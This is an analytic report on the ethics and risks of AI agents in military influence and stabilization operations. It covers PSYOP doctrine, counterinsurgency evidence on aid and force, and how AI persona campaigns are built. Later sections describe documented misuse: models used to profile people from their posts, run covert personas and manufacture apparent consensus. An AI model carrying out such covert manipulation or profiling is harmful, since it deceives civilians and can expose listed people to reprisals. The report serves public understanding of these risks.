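# AI agents in military influence and stabilization operations: ethics and risks

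## What influence and stabilization operations are, and where AI agents enter

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a chosen audience believes, feels or does. Armed forces aim these operations at enemy troops, foreign governments, and civilians living where those forces fight or keep order. Until recently, people wrote every leaflet, broadcast and social media post. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write the messages and converse with people who reply for as long as they want to talk. Some governments already use them for this, and others are looking to buy systems.

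Armed forces wanted to win over civilians long before AI existed. The "hearts and minds" doctrine holds that a force defeats an insurgency by winning the population's support, or at least its cooperation. A battalion may have only a handful of interpreters for a town of fifty thousand people, and AI agents could fill that gap because a language model can talk with many residents at once. How residents respond depends heavily on the operation's purpose and on who they think is speaking.

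### What armies call it

The US military calls its work to influence foreign audiences psychological operations, or PSYOP. Between 2010 and late 2025 the official name was military information support operations, or MISO, which many of the papers relevant to AI still use. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, restored the old name on 2 December 2025 through the Department of War memorandum *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025). His predecessors had wanted to avoid the negative connotations of PSYOP, but he thought the term described the work better and would help to "revive the warrior ethos". The work itself stayed the same. Under the memorandum, the two names are interchangeable and officials may still write MISO when they quote statutes. Army Times' *The Army's psychological operations community is getting its name back* (2017)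 reported that the Army was already returning to PSYOP as the name for its people, while keeping MISO for what they do.

Hegseth defines these operations as ones that "convey selected information and indicators to foreign audiences" to influence their emotions, motives, reasoning and ultimately behaviour. The information can be true and still be PSYOP, because it is selected for its effect. The US doctrine manual on the subject, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Information Support Operations*, allows for friendly and neutral audiences as well as enemies. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth issues directive to bring back 'psyop' terminology* (2025) notes the strict laws meant to keep military information operations away from Americans.

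Other terms in this field are unsettled. NATO used the spelling "PsyOps" in an edition of *Allied Joint Doctrine for Psychological Operations* that is no longer current. "Propaganda" was a neutral term in US doctrine until the Pentagon gave it a negative definition in 2010, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time in *DoD "Clarifies" Doctrine on Psychological Operations*. The next edition of the doctrine dropped the definition. "Information warfare" had no official US government definition as of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

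### Beating an enemy, governing a town, unsettling a rival

A stabilization operation is military and civilian work to restore order, services and accepted government during or after a conflict. The Department of Defense's *Stabilization* (2018), still the source of the official US definition, describes it as a political endeavour whose goal is that "locally legitimate authorities and systems can peaceably manage conflict". Civilian agencies normally lead, while soldiers support them by providing security, keeping basic public order and meeting the population's immediate needs.

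Counterinsurgency aims to defeat an armed movement that is trying to overthrow a government or break its hold on a region, and to address the grievances that feed the movement. In an occupation, a foreign army holds territory and exercises authority over the people there without their government's consent. Stabilization, counterinsurgency and occupation often overlap in practice, and influence work can serve any of them. The Department of Defense's *Irregular Warfare* (2025) lists counterinsurgency, stabilization and military information support operations (MISO) as separate activities.

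The goals of influence work change with the stage of the war. Under the Joint Chiefs' manual, psychological operations during the fighting encourage desertion and surrender and create dissension in the enemy's ranks. Once the fighting dies down, they aim to win acceptance for friendly forces and support for the host government. In the last phase, they aim to "gain and hold the population's trust and confidence" in the local army and paramilitary forces. Influence work against a rival state has a different purpose. The Department of Defense says that it maintains, alongside allies, the ability to erode an adversary's legitimacy, influence and political will.

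These aims conflict. A commander who deceives an enemy unit about the time of an attack needs the deception to last only until the attack. Andrew Lohn, a former National Security Council official, told The Intercept that he would not much mind if foreign soldiers wrongly expected a raid on Wednesday morning rather than Tuesday night. A commander who governs a town will still need its residents to report bombs and use the courts next year. A campaign to unsettle a rival can succeed by leaving people unwilling to believe anyone, but that outcome would be disastrous in a stabilization operation. A technique's success at one aim is therefore little evidence that it will work for the others.

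One of the quieter influence operations took place in Peru in 2012 and 2013. According to the Joint Chiefs, an American team helped the Peruvian government publicise its aid projects in Spanish and Quechua, through radio, handbills and posters, and advertise rewards for information about terrorist crimes. Peruvian police and soldiers delivered the reward notices. When they collected their money, several informants said they had called because of the print and radio messages. This is better evidence than most such programmes can offer, but it comes only from people who responded and doesn't show how the messages affected anyone else.

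The US Army is moving its specialists away from this sort of task. *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* (Wasickanin, 2026) describes a new qualification course that has shifted from messages for large populations to influencing an enemy commander's next move, with AI among the tools. In September 2026 the Army also inactivated one of its four PSYOP groups (Ioanes, 2026, *US Army's 8th Psychological Operations Group inactivated*). If fewer soldiers train to persuade civilians, software for doing so may look more attractive, and fewer people will be able to judge whether it works well.

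### Who appears to be speaking

An open message identifies its real sponsor, as when a leaflet carries the army's crest or a radio station announces who runs it. An unattributed message names no sponsor, and a falsely attributed message names someone else, perhaps a local mother, a student group or the enemy's own command. Older writing on propaganda calls these three types white, grey and black. Unattributed and falsely attributed messages are both "covert" because they hide the sponsor.

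The Joint Chiefs require US planners to state each programme's attribution in advance, along with its objectives, themes and audiences. Under the Department of Defense's 2025 instruction, activities may be "non-attributable", meaning that they hide their source or sponsor, and whether the military's part in a mission should be apparent depends on the circumstances. Public affairs staff, by contrast, deal openly with the press and public, and ExecutiveGov reports that they should cite the use of generative AI when they create or edit images with it.

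Whether a message discloses its real source is separate from whether it is true, since an army can lie under its own name and a fake account can post an accurate warning about a minefield. The American campaign against Chinese Covid vaccines in the Philippines, which began in 2020, misled people about both its source and the facts. According to a Reuters investigation recounted by The Intercept and DefenseScoop, the military used fake social media accounts, and its posts called a vaccine "fake" even though the World Health Organization had called it safe and effective.

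### Models, agents and personas

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, which words tend to follow which. It gives each possible next word a probability based on the text so far, adds one of the likely words, and repeats the step with the longer text. *The Dangers of Overreliance on Generative AI in the CT Fight* (Clark, 2025) describes the simplest case, in which the model returns "dog" because that word has the highest probability. Further training turns this into a system that can answer questions or take on a role. The basic step doesn't check whether a sentence is true, so a fluent answer can still be wrong.

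An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and with limited human input. Ordinary software gives the model the goal, lets it use tools such as a search engine or a social media account, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. An agent given the goal of improving a town's opinion of its new police could read the local forum each morning, pick out the complaints, draft replies in dialect, post them, and adjust the next day's replies based on the reactions. A human supervisor might approve every post, or might set the goal and check on the agent once a week.

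An AI persona is an invented person whose words, and often face and voice, come from AI. An AI agent can operate personas, and a single agent could run hundreds of them, but a conscript with a chatbot can also run one by hand. Cloning a real person is a separate technique. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, a US counter-intelligence official warns of fakes "convincing enough to fool the people who know the real person best".

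New US documents may use another label, since the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

### Trust in what, exactly

"Winning trust" can mean three things. Trust in a message is the belief that a particular claim is true. Trust in a messenger is the belief that the speaker is honest, knows the subject and means well. Trust in an authority is the willingness to rely on an army, a police force or a government, for example by reporting a buried bomb, taking a land dispute to court or staying in town instead of leaving.

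People can easily believe a message without seeing its sender as legitimate. A farmer, for example, may believe an occupying army's warning about mines and still want the army gone. The Joint Chiefs' manual draws a similar distinction when it recommends local production and broadcasting, which may make messages more credible and may also reinforce the host government's legitimacy.

Discussions of AI in this work concern three kinds of system, and each seeks a different mix of trust.

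| System | What it does | What the civilian learns | Trust it seeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persona | Posts, comments and chats as an invented local or sympathiser | That a person is speaking; the machine and its sponsor stay hidden | In the messenger, and so in the message |
| Disclosed chatbot | Answers questions on matters such as aid, curfews or compensation | That it is a machine, and who runs it | In the message; in the authority, if the answers prove right |
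| Physical robot | Patrols, carries supplies, looks for explosives or speaks to passers-by | That a machine is present and often whose it is, but not necessarily who controls it or what it records | In the authority that sent it |

Stabilization depends on trust in an authority, which a covert persona cannot build directly. A resident who grows fond of a friendly neighbour online does not know that the army is behind the account, so the fondness does not extend to the army. The persona can help only by passing on claims that make the army or the police look better. Residents feel less warmth toward a disclosed chatbot at first, but they credit the force that runs it for useful answers and blame it for bad ones.

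Large numbers of personas can also influence people who do not trust any single one of them. If fifty accounts complain about the same militia, a resident may take none of them seriously and still conclude that most of the community opposes it. This false appearance of majority opinion is called manufactured consensus.

### What exists and what somebody would like to exist

Writing on this subject tends to mix up operations that have happened, systems that a military would like to buy, and ideas proposed in articles.

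A use is documented when investigators, journalists or a technology company have found it in operation. According to The Intercept, OpenAI reported in May 2024 that Iranian, Chinese and Russian actors had used its tools in covert influence campaigns, none of them particularly successful. The models have improved a great deal since then, so that assessment is dated. Researchers have also traced wartime campaigns directed at residents of occupied Ukraine and at Iranians. The evidence on GoLaxy, a Chinese system for tailored propaganda, is weaker. The New York Times, drawing on internal materials, reported that it had been used in campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but the claim that it can reshape public opinion comes from the company itself. Defense One cites Ibrahim Traoré, the leader of Burkina Faso's junta, as an example of how easily a minor dictator can use AI tools on a population.

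A use is "sought" when a government has asked for it but nobody has shown that it works or exists. According to The Intercept, US Special Operations Command, the lead command for PSYOP, has listed AI agents that would "increase the scale of influence operations" among the technology it hopes to buy within five to seven years. The list is good evidence that the command wants such agents, but poor evidence that anyone has working ones.

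A use counts as proposed if it has only been argued for or rehearsed. CSIAC's *Artificial Intelligence as a Force Multiplier in U.S. Military Information Campaigns*, from a Pentagon-sponsored research centre, argues that US information operations must adopt AI. Its main example is Cyber Fortress, an exercise in Virginia on a simulated internet with mock news sites and social networks. The soldiers playing the attacker used AI to write messages for particular ethnic groups, monitor the reactions and adjust their approach. They also used it to generate whole comment threads, to create what the article calls "an illusion of grassroots support or opposition". The article gives no measure of whether anyone's opinion changed, and players in an exercise have much less at stake than residents of a war zone.

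Armies have used robots for years to dispose of bombs, but using them to win over residents is still mostly a proposal. Chatbots that are labeled as AI are common in civilian government. It is much harder to find ones that an army runs for people living under its control.

The list of documented cases is biased because investigators catch clumsy operations more easily than good ones, and Western companies and researchers look hardest at Russia, China and Iran. The shortage of American cases is therefore weak evidence of restraint. US Central Command secretly ran a network of Twitter and Facebook accounts that pushed bogus news articles until researchers exposed it in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the Philippine vaccine campaign started in 2020.

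## How armies have tried to win over civilians, and what the field evidence shows

According to *Weaponising the mind* (Dawson, Khan and Nartey, 2025), civilians received food and gifts along with propaganda during the Second World War. Modern forces still quote a doctrine that took shape a few years later in a British colony.

### Malaya: fences first, then clinics

In 1948 the Malayan Communist Party began an armed revolt against British rule. Its fighters, most of them ethnic Chinese, hid in the jungle, and Chinese squatters who farmed along its edge supplied them with food, money and news. Lieutenant-General Sir Harold Briggs, who became director of operations in 1950, set out to separate the fighters from the squatters. Under the Briggs Plan the authorities resettled roughly half a million people, most of them squatters, in several hundred fenced "New Villages" with police posts and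 tight controls on food, and gave them little say in the move.

General Sir Gerald Templer arrived in February 1952 with authority over both the army and the civil government. He said the answer lay in people's hearts and minds, not in more troops in the jungle, though he later called hearts and minds "that nauseating phrase I think I invented". During his time the New Villages gained clinics, schools and elected councils, and Britain moved towards granting independence. Templer could also be harsh. After a deadly ambush near the town of Tanjong Malim, he confined residents to their homes for 22 hours a day, cut their rice ration and had households fill in a confidential questionnaire about the guerrillas.

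Historians disagree about whether persuasion or control of the population did more to win the war in Malaya. Richard Stubbs, in *Hearts and Minds in Guerrilla Warfare* (1989), gives much of the credit to the political and social measures of the Templer years. Karl Hack's *Iron Claws on Malaya* (1999) puts the turning point earlier. It argues that resettlement and population control had already pushed the Communists into changing course in October 1951, when party leaders told their fighters to cut back on attacks that hurt ordinary people. Templer arrived four months later. In *The Malayan Emergency as Counter-Insurgency Paradigm* (2009), Hack added that the mix of methods changed from phase to phase, and that persuasion became more prominent once the security forces had the upper hand.

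In *"Hearts and Minds"? British Counter-Insurgency from Malaya to Iraq* (2009), Paul Dixon argues that the phrase "hearts and minds" is misleading because it suggests a campaign of minimum force, when the real one was highly coercive and involved serious abuses.

The dates support Hack's account of what broke the insurgency's momentum, since a clinic that opened in 1953 can't explain a retreat that party leaders ordered in 1951. But they don't show whether coercion alone would have kept the villages quiet for the rest of the decade. Malaya is also an awkward model for other wars, because the guerrillas drew mainly on one minority and had little help from abroad.

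### From Vietnam to the American field manual

In the early 1960s, South Vietnam's government tried a version of the New Villages, the Strategic Hamlet Program, with advice from a British veteran of Malaya. It had largely collapsed by 1964. American troops arrived in force the next year and used two approaches. The Marines stationed troops in communities and ran development programmes there, while the Army relied on firepower and on raids to find and destroy the enemy. Firepower dominated, and Dell and Querubin, in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2017), put the total at about 500 pounds of explosives for every inhabitant of South Vietnam.

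The US Army and Marine Corps returned to the subject in December 2006, when the war in Iraq was going badly, with the field manual FM 3-24, which *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) quotes at length. The manual compares counterinsurgents without good intelligence to "blind boxers" who waste energy and may hurt people they never meant to hit, and those with good intelligence to surgeons. It also presents aid as partly a way of getting information, crediting a Vietnam-era civil aid programme with improving intelligence by meeting people's basic needs.

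It is also conditional. According to the manual, commanders should make sure that "noncompliance with government policies has an economic price" and show people that "peace pays".

The main tool for winning over civilians in Iraq and Afghanistan was the Commander's Emergency Response Program (CERP), which gave officers money for local projects such as water supply, schools and rubbish collection. The average project in Iraq cost about $104,000 and lasted 87 days, far less than the power stations and other large works that the US government was funding at the same time. In a 2010 survey of 210 officers and officials who ran the programme in Afghanistan, 61 percent said they would halt a project if local support for the insurgents grew. Berman and colleagues themselves describe withholding services from rebel-held areas as a form of collective punishment.

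### When a civilian informs

Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan could usually beat the insurgents they found, but they had trouble finding them. Some residents knew where the insurgents were, and Berman and colleagues built a model of insurgency around that fact. It has three players: rebels who attack the government, a government that wants less violence, and a community that can pass on information anonymously.

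The game runs in four steps.

1. The community starts with an attitude, *n*, which measures how much it dislikes living under government control. Neither the government nor the rebels can observe it exactly.
2. The government chooses a level of services, *g*, and a level of military effort, *m*. At the same time the rebels choose a level of violence, *v*.
3. The community sees what both sides have done and chooses how much information to share, *i*, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).
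4. One side ends up in control of the area, and everyone lives with the result.

The probability that the government gains control is *h(m)* × *i*, where *i* represents tips and *h(m)* rises from zero toward one as the government's military effort grows from nothing. Because the model multiplies the two terms, the government needs both tips and soldiers who can act on them to have any chance of control.

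Next come the payoffs. Let *c* stand for the community's ordinary consumption and *u* for the satisfaction it gets, which rises with whatever is inside the brackets. Under government control the community gets *u(c + g − n)*, because it enjoys the services but dislikes the rulers. Under rebel control it gets *u(c − v)*: the government withdraws its services, and residents suffer from crossfire and other effects of the fighting. The community informs if the first amount is larger than the second. Consumption appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves this rule:

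*i\** = 1 if *n* < *g* + *v*

*i\** = 0 if *n* ≥ *g* + *v*

Suppose a farmer knows who buried a bomb beside the road. On a common scale of welfare, his dislike of the government is 5, the value of its services to him is 2, and the harm he suffers from the rebels' violence is 2. He keeps quiet because his dislike is greater than the other two combined, which total 4. The government then repairs the irrigation pump and sends a judge who settles land disputes fairly, which raises the value of its services to 4. The total is now 6, which is greater than his dislike, so he reports the bomb.

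The rebels can respond by attacking less. If they reduce the harm from their violence to 1, the two sides of the rule are equal and the farmer stays silent again. The government gets no tip but faces fewer attacks, so the model predicts that services will reduce violence even where residents don't end up informing.

Neither side knows the farmer's exact attitude. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, services and violence that add up to 4 give a 40 percent chance of a tip, and a total of 6 gives a 60 percent chance. If military effort is high enough that *h(m)* equals one half, increasing the total from 4 to 6 raises the government's chance of control from 20 to 30 percent.

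The result depends on aid ending when the government loses control of the village. If the pump keeps running no matter who is in control, *g* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, just as consumption did. The farmer then informs only if *n* is less than *v*, and the government has gained nothing by providing the aid. Policing and courts fit the model well because a government that loses an area can no longer provide them, while a paved road fits badly because people can still use it after the government has gone.

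In an extension of the model, the rebels can punish communities that inform, which has the same effect as a rise in *n*. If the farmer expects a reprisal to leave him worse off by 2, he won't talk even if he gets both the pump and the judge. Rebel services and civilian deaths caused by the government also make people less willing to inform. One reason to offer a public good instead of paying for tips is that it protects the informer's anonymity, whereas a villager who suddenly has a lot of cash is easy to spot.

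This model assumes that people act out of self-interest, though the paper acknowledges that some act out of conviction. Its argument requires only that services can sway people who are close to undecided.

### Aid in Iraq

Berman and colleagues tested the model on Iraq's 104 districts from 2004 to 2008. They compared 168,730 recorded attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces with spending on almost 30,000 local projects worth about $3.1 billion, nearly all of it from the commanders' programme.

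Commanders sent aid money to places where they expected trouble, so districts with more spending also had more attacks. To account for this, the researchers compared changes in spending with changes in violence within each district from one half-year to the next, and allowed for trends that were already under way. After these adjustments, each extra dollar per resident in 2007 and 2008 went with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 residents over half a year.

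Over the whole period, Iraq averaged 58.6 attacks per 100,000 residents in each half-year, and the programme spent about $10.56 per resident. If the later relationship is causal and holds at that scale, that spending would prevent about 17 attacks per 100,000 residents. Preventing all 58.6 would take $37 per resident, three and a half times what commanders spent.

The same kind of spending had no detectable effect between 2004 and 2006. Early in 2007 American units began moving out of large bases and into neighbourhoods, and by May they had more than 60 outposts across Baghdad. Officers who lived closer to residents probably learned more about what those residents wanted. This would also explain why projects of up to $50,000, which battalions could approve with less outside interference, reduced violence six or seven times as much per dollar as larger ones. Reconstruction money from outside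 the programme, about 90 percent of the total, did not reduce violence.

Extra troops arrived at the same time as the new tactics, which makes it hard to separate their effects. The researchers got essentially the same result when they excluded Baghdad, where most of the reinforcements went. That is reassuring, though the aid was not assigned at random. They accept that other mechanisms, such as jobs or the co-opting of local leaders, could produce a similar pattern. Violence in Sunni areas also began to fall in late summer 2006, before the nationwide change of strategy, when leaders in Anbar decided to turn against foreign militants and share what they knew. In the model's terms, the Iraqi leaders' own decision lowered *n*.

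Attack records can also be hard to interpret, because some attacks have commercial motives. In 2006 a battalion in central Baghdad paid for rubbish collection, and gunmen working for the owner of a rival rubbish firm attacked the trucks.

### Why aid can draw fire

Joseph Felter, who helped write the Iraq paper, also worked on a Philippine study that suggested the opposite, *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Johnston and Felter, 2014). It examined KALAHI-CIDSS, a programme of small community projects that began in 2003. According to the World Bank's *Do local development projects during civil conflict increase or decrease violence?*, the programme had reached 4,000 villages in 184 municipalities by 2009. Only municipalities below a poverty cut-off could join, and *Aid Under Fire* compared those that had barely qualified with those that had barely missed out. The two groups should have been nearly identical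 apart from the programme, so the design is stronger than the one available in Iraq.

Conflict casualties increased greatly in the municipalities that barely qualified. Insurgents started most of the extra incidents while the programme was still being prepared. Crost and colleagues think the insurgents were trying to sabotage a programme whose success would have reduced their support. Residents' disappointment with the finished projects can't explain the violence, because most of the building came later.

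Rebels can restrain themselves to keep residents quiet, or they can attack the project before anyone benefits from it, an option the basic Iraq model leaves out. Their choice probably depends on how well the government can protect the work. American forces in Iraq had an enormous advantage in mobility and firepower, and many governments facing a rural insurgency have no comparable advantage. The form of the aid may matter as well. In *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence* (2016), the same three researchers found signs that cash payments to poor Filipino families reduced violence. In an interview with CISAC, a Stanford security research centre, Felter advised continuing to deliver aid but planning for unintended consequences.

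Christoph Zürcher, a political scientist at the University of Ottawa, has twice gathered the evidence on aid and violence. His first review, *What Do We (Not) Know About Development Aid and Violence?* (2017), covered 19 studies. For the update, *The impact of development aid on organised violence* (2020), he screened more than 11,000 and kept the 32 that could say something about cause and effect. They yielded 34 separate cases:

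| Effect of aid on violence | Cases |
|---|---|
| More violence | 14 |
| No effect | 8 |
| Less violence | 7 |
| More or less, depending on context | 5 |

No type of aid was consistently associated with less violence. Besides sabotage, Zürcher points to predation, in which insurgents loot or tax the aid and use the proceeds to fight. Aid worked best when a respected authority distributed it fairly, the project was small and involved local people, and the insurgents had little capacity to sabotage it, conditions that seldom occur together in a war.

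This tally gives a tiny effect the same weight as a huge one, and well over half the original cases come from Afghanistan or Iraq. Even so, it rules out the assumption that aid normally calms a conflict. Later research hasn't produced agreement either. *Foreign Aid and Local Conflict Dynamics in Africa* (Bitzer et al., 2025) still calls the evidence mixed and notes that the studies are hard to compare because they cover different countries and periods.

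Aid has been no more reliable at winning civilians' support than at reducing violence. Lyall, Zhou and Imai, in *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (2020), ran a randomised trial with 2,597 young people in Kandahar whom they considered at risk of joining the violence. Vocational training improved livelihoods a little and barely changed which side participants supported. Cash alone did not raise incomes, and it increased support for the government only briefly before that support fell again. Mercy Corps, the aid organisation that ran the programmes, reported better results among those who received both training and cash.

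Winning over civilians seems to require security first, as it did in Malaya. Dell and Querubin describe a randomised experiment by Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2012) on Afghanistan's largest development programme. People in villages that took part thought better of the government, and the villages became safer, but only in regions that were already fairly secure.

### What force does to support

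The best evidence on force comes from the way an American computer program rounded security scores during the Vietnam War. Officials combined answers to 169 questions to give each hamlet a score between 1 and 5, with higher scores for safer places. The program rounded each score to a whole number, which Air Force planners used when they chose targets. A hamlet at 3.49 appeared as a 3 and one at 3.51 as a 4, though the two were practically the same. As a result of the rounding, hamlets just below a threshold were more likely to be bombed than those just above it.

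Dell and Querubin used these near-ties to estimate the effects of bombing. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points (the sample average was 38 percent). The Viet Cong's political branch was 25 points more likely to be active. Local officials of the government that the bombing was supposed to protect became 25 points less likely to collect taxes systematically, and the share of people in non-communist civic groups fell by 13 points from an average of 29 percent.

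Public opinion surveys and troop records showed the same pattern as the security ratings, which the officers who filled them in might have had reasons to skew. A 1969 pilot, in which officials calculated the scores but did not pass them on, produced no such effects. The researchers also found little evidence that bombing one place had frightened its neighbours into submission.

In their second comparison, Dell and Querubin looked at hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary between the northernmost military region, under the Marines, and the next one south, under the Army. Hamlets on the Marine side had better schooling and health care, suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks and were less likely to have armed Viet Cong nearby. People in the Marine region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans and 38 percentage points more likely to call the American presence beneficial.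 They also had more confidence in South Vietnam's army and police.

This second result is less secure. Only 13 hamlets near the line had opinion surveys, so the researchers had to compare attitudes in places up to 100 kilometres from it. The two services may also have differed in ways other than strategy, such as how they rotated their officers. The Viet Cong's political organisation was about as common on both sides of the line, so friendlier opinions did not mean that this rival government had gone. The comparison also cannot show whether the Marines' approach was better than staying out of the war.

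Force doesn't always increase attacks. Dell and Querubin cite Jason Lyall's 2009 work on Chechnya, where Russian artillery crews, some of them drunk, fired on villages more or less at random. Insurgent attacks from those villages fell substantially. This might encourage an army that only wants fewer attacks, but a count of attacks doesn't measure what residents thought of the army afterwards, which matters if it needs them to use its courts.

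Opinions are hard to measure in a war zone because an honest answer can get someone killed. Lyall, Blair and Imai, in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013), avoided asking directly by using an endorsement experiment in 204 Afghan villages, all in provinces where Pashtuns, the Taliban's main base of support, are the majority. In this method, interviewers ask everyone about the same policy but tell a randomly chosen group that a particular combatant backs it. If the policy is less popular in the group told that ISAF, NATO's force in Afghanistan, supports it, the difference reflects people's view of ISAF, which they never have to state aloud.

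People whom ISAF had harmed supported it less and the Taliban more, but those whom the Taliban had harmed did not become more supportive of ISAF. Residents seem to have judged outsiders and insiders by different standards, so an army is unlikely to gain civilian support from its enemy's cruelty.

### Messages with little behind them

The fullest assessment of American influence work in one of these wars is Arturo Munoz's *U.S. Military Information Operations in Afghanistan* (2012), which the research organisation RAND produced at the Marine Corps' request. Munoz reviewed psychological operations from 2001 to 2010, using participants' accounts, military reports, interviews with Afghans and opinion polls. The most successful work was done face to face, through meetings with councils of elders, talks with local leaders and personal relationships with Afghan journalists. The worst failure was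 that American forces could not counter Taliban propaganda about civilian casualties. Munoz concluded that if the aim was to bring most people in contested areas firmly onto the government's side, the effort had not achieved it.

Munoz's evidence is weaker than the bombing study's, because he had no comparison group and people who ran a programme tend to judge it less harshly than others do. Still, the main failure he identified is the one we would expect from the survey experiment. When ISAF killed civilians, the Taliban could truthfully publicize the deaths, and better-written leaflets could not change what had happened. Reminding villagers of the Taliban's own killings was a poor reply, because those killings did not win ISAF support even among those the Taliban had harmed.

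The information-sharing model suggests that messages might still work by telling people about *g* and *m*, though they can't supply either. A farmer who has never heard of the new judge won't consider him when deciding whether to give a tip, so a radio announcement may bring in a tip that the judge alone would not. The reward notices in Peru worked this way, with real money behind them. If the government promises a judge who never comes, it might get one tip, but residents will then learn not to trust its promises.

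In the model, messages could also lower *n*, the dislike itself. If persuasion brought the farmer from 5 down to 3, he would report the bomb without any new services. But where researchers have recorded large shifts in sympathy, the causes appear to have been things like air strikes, soldiers' conduct and the choices of local leaders. And a farmer's warmer opinion of the government helps the army very little if he fears reprisals or knows that no patrol will come when he calls.

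Leaflets did appear to work in the 1991 Gulf War. Dawson and colleagues note that they helped persuade more than 100,000 Iraqi soldiers to surrender. Those soldiers had been under heavy bombing for weeks, and the leaflets described a danger they could already see and offered a way out that the coalition could provide. The soldiers also had a single decision to make, whether to surrender, unlike the residents of a town.

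None of these field studies tested messages alone, so they can't rule out that messages alone sometimes work. They do suggest that an army would probably do better to spend money on protecting people than on persuasion, and that good messages are unlikely to make up for civilians it has killed. A direct test would send the same messages to similar districts, some with working police and services and some without, then count tips from civilians and survey their opinions. Armies keep their records of informants secret, which is one reason researchers have relied on surveys and data on attacks.

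## How an AI persona operation is built and run

An AI persona that chats with residents is the visible part of a longer process. Before it posts anything, its operators have to learn what people are talking about, decide whom to address and choose a message. Afterwards they have to work out whether the message had any effect.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Public posts, news, sometimes voter records or group chats | A picture of who is talking, and about what |
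| Sorting | Those posts and accounts | Audience groups, or a list of named people |
| Testing | Draft messages and simulated residents | Predicted reactions |
| Generating | A message, an audience and an invented identity | Profiles, posts, images and articles |
| Posting and replying | The generated material and residents' comments | Public threads and private conversations |
| Measuring | Views, replies and news coverage | A report that guides the next round |

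The evidence on these steps comes from organizations with very different motives. US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) has listed what it would like to buy. GoLaxy, a Chinese company, described its own system in papers that later leaked. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and ChatGPT models, have reported what banned operators had done with those models. The most detailed of these reports, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers nine influence operations. Anthropic's investigators can see operators write a campaign with Claude, but not what happens to the material afterward. Neither company can see what people do with models they run on their own computers.

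### Collecting posts and sorting people

In its 2025 list, as quoted by The Intercept, SOCOM asks for "automated systems to scrape the information environment, analyze the situation and respond". Scraping means copying posts in bulk. In *Channeling Augustus*, Yayboke proposes a version with more human checks. Some agents suggest which sites and accounts matter in the target country, and people approve the list. Other agents then collect the posts, sort them and alert commanders to sudden changes. Yayboke is chief operating officer of an AI company, FilterLabs.AI, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea.

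GoLaxy claims to have automated much of this already. Its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, gathers each day's political events from many platforms and tracks the mood and loyalties of major accounts. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) describes the next step, in which the company says it filtered 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users down to about 3,000 key people. For Taiwan, users could ask the system which politicians led anti-China campaigns in a particular place. According to *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), GoLaxy then uses its profiles to engage and manipulate people through AI personas that adapt to them.

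Some of this material reads like a sales pitch, apparently for senior leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Benson told The Record that he was "very skeptical" when he first saw the files. He later found that the Academy had founded GoLaxy and that the company employed nearly 1,000 people. Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. GoLaxy is part of a larger industry. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a Chinese system in which private firms supply the state with censorship, surveillance and propaganda services.

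Anthropic caught a different company doing the sorting step. An operator working for, or as part of, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor, gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time. Claude returned each author's likely location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for each finding. In Malaysia, a platform that Anthropic linked to a Turkish technology firm combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies.

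People still choose the sources and categories, and they can choose badly. A town's online posts overrepresent residents who have phones, time and little fear of who might read them. A farmer who knows who buried a bomb may never have posted anything. A confidence rating doesn't fix a bad guess, because the same model produces both.

A list of people to persuade can also be used to punish them. SOCOM wants software that can "access profiles, networks, and systems" of anyone trying to discredit its messages, so that it can tailor messages to them. An operation that Anthropic linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. If such a file leaked in a contested town, people listed in it could be killed, even if its labels were wrong.

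### Rehearsing on simulated people

SOCOM also wants to test campaigns on "agent-based replicas of individuals and groups", and eventually on models of entire societies. In the simplest version, a planner gives a language model a short biography, perhaps of a 40-year-old shopkeeper from a minority district, and asks it to react to a draft message as that person would. Software repeats this for thousands of biographies and compares the reactions to each draft. This method costs far less than a survey, and nobody has to visit a dangerous district.

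Evidence that such replicas resemble real people is mixed. In an early American test, *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey respondents and found that its answers reproduced many of the patterns in theirs. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT's average answers came close to those of real Americans, but its answers varied too little from person to person, and the same prompt gave different results a few months later. That might be tolerable for a planner who needs only an average, but not for one who needs to know whether a tenth of the town is furious.

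Models also seem to do worse outside rich Western countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus and colleagues compared a model's answers with international surveys. By default, the answers were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking the model to answer as someone from another country shifted its answers towards opinion there, though the new answers sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions didn't reliably help. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, cites a test across 36 countries in which models could tell opposing cultural values apart but didn't consistently match them to the persona's country.

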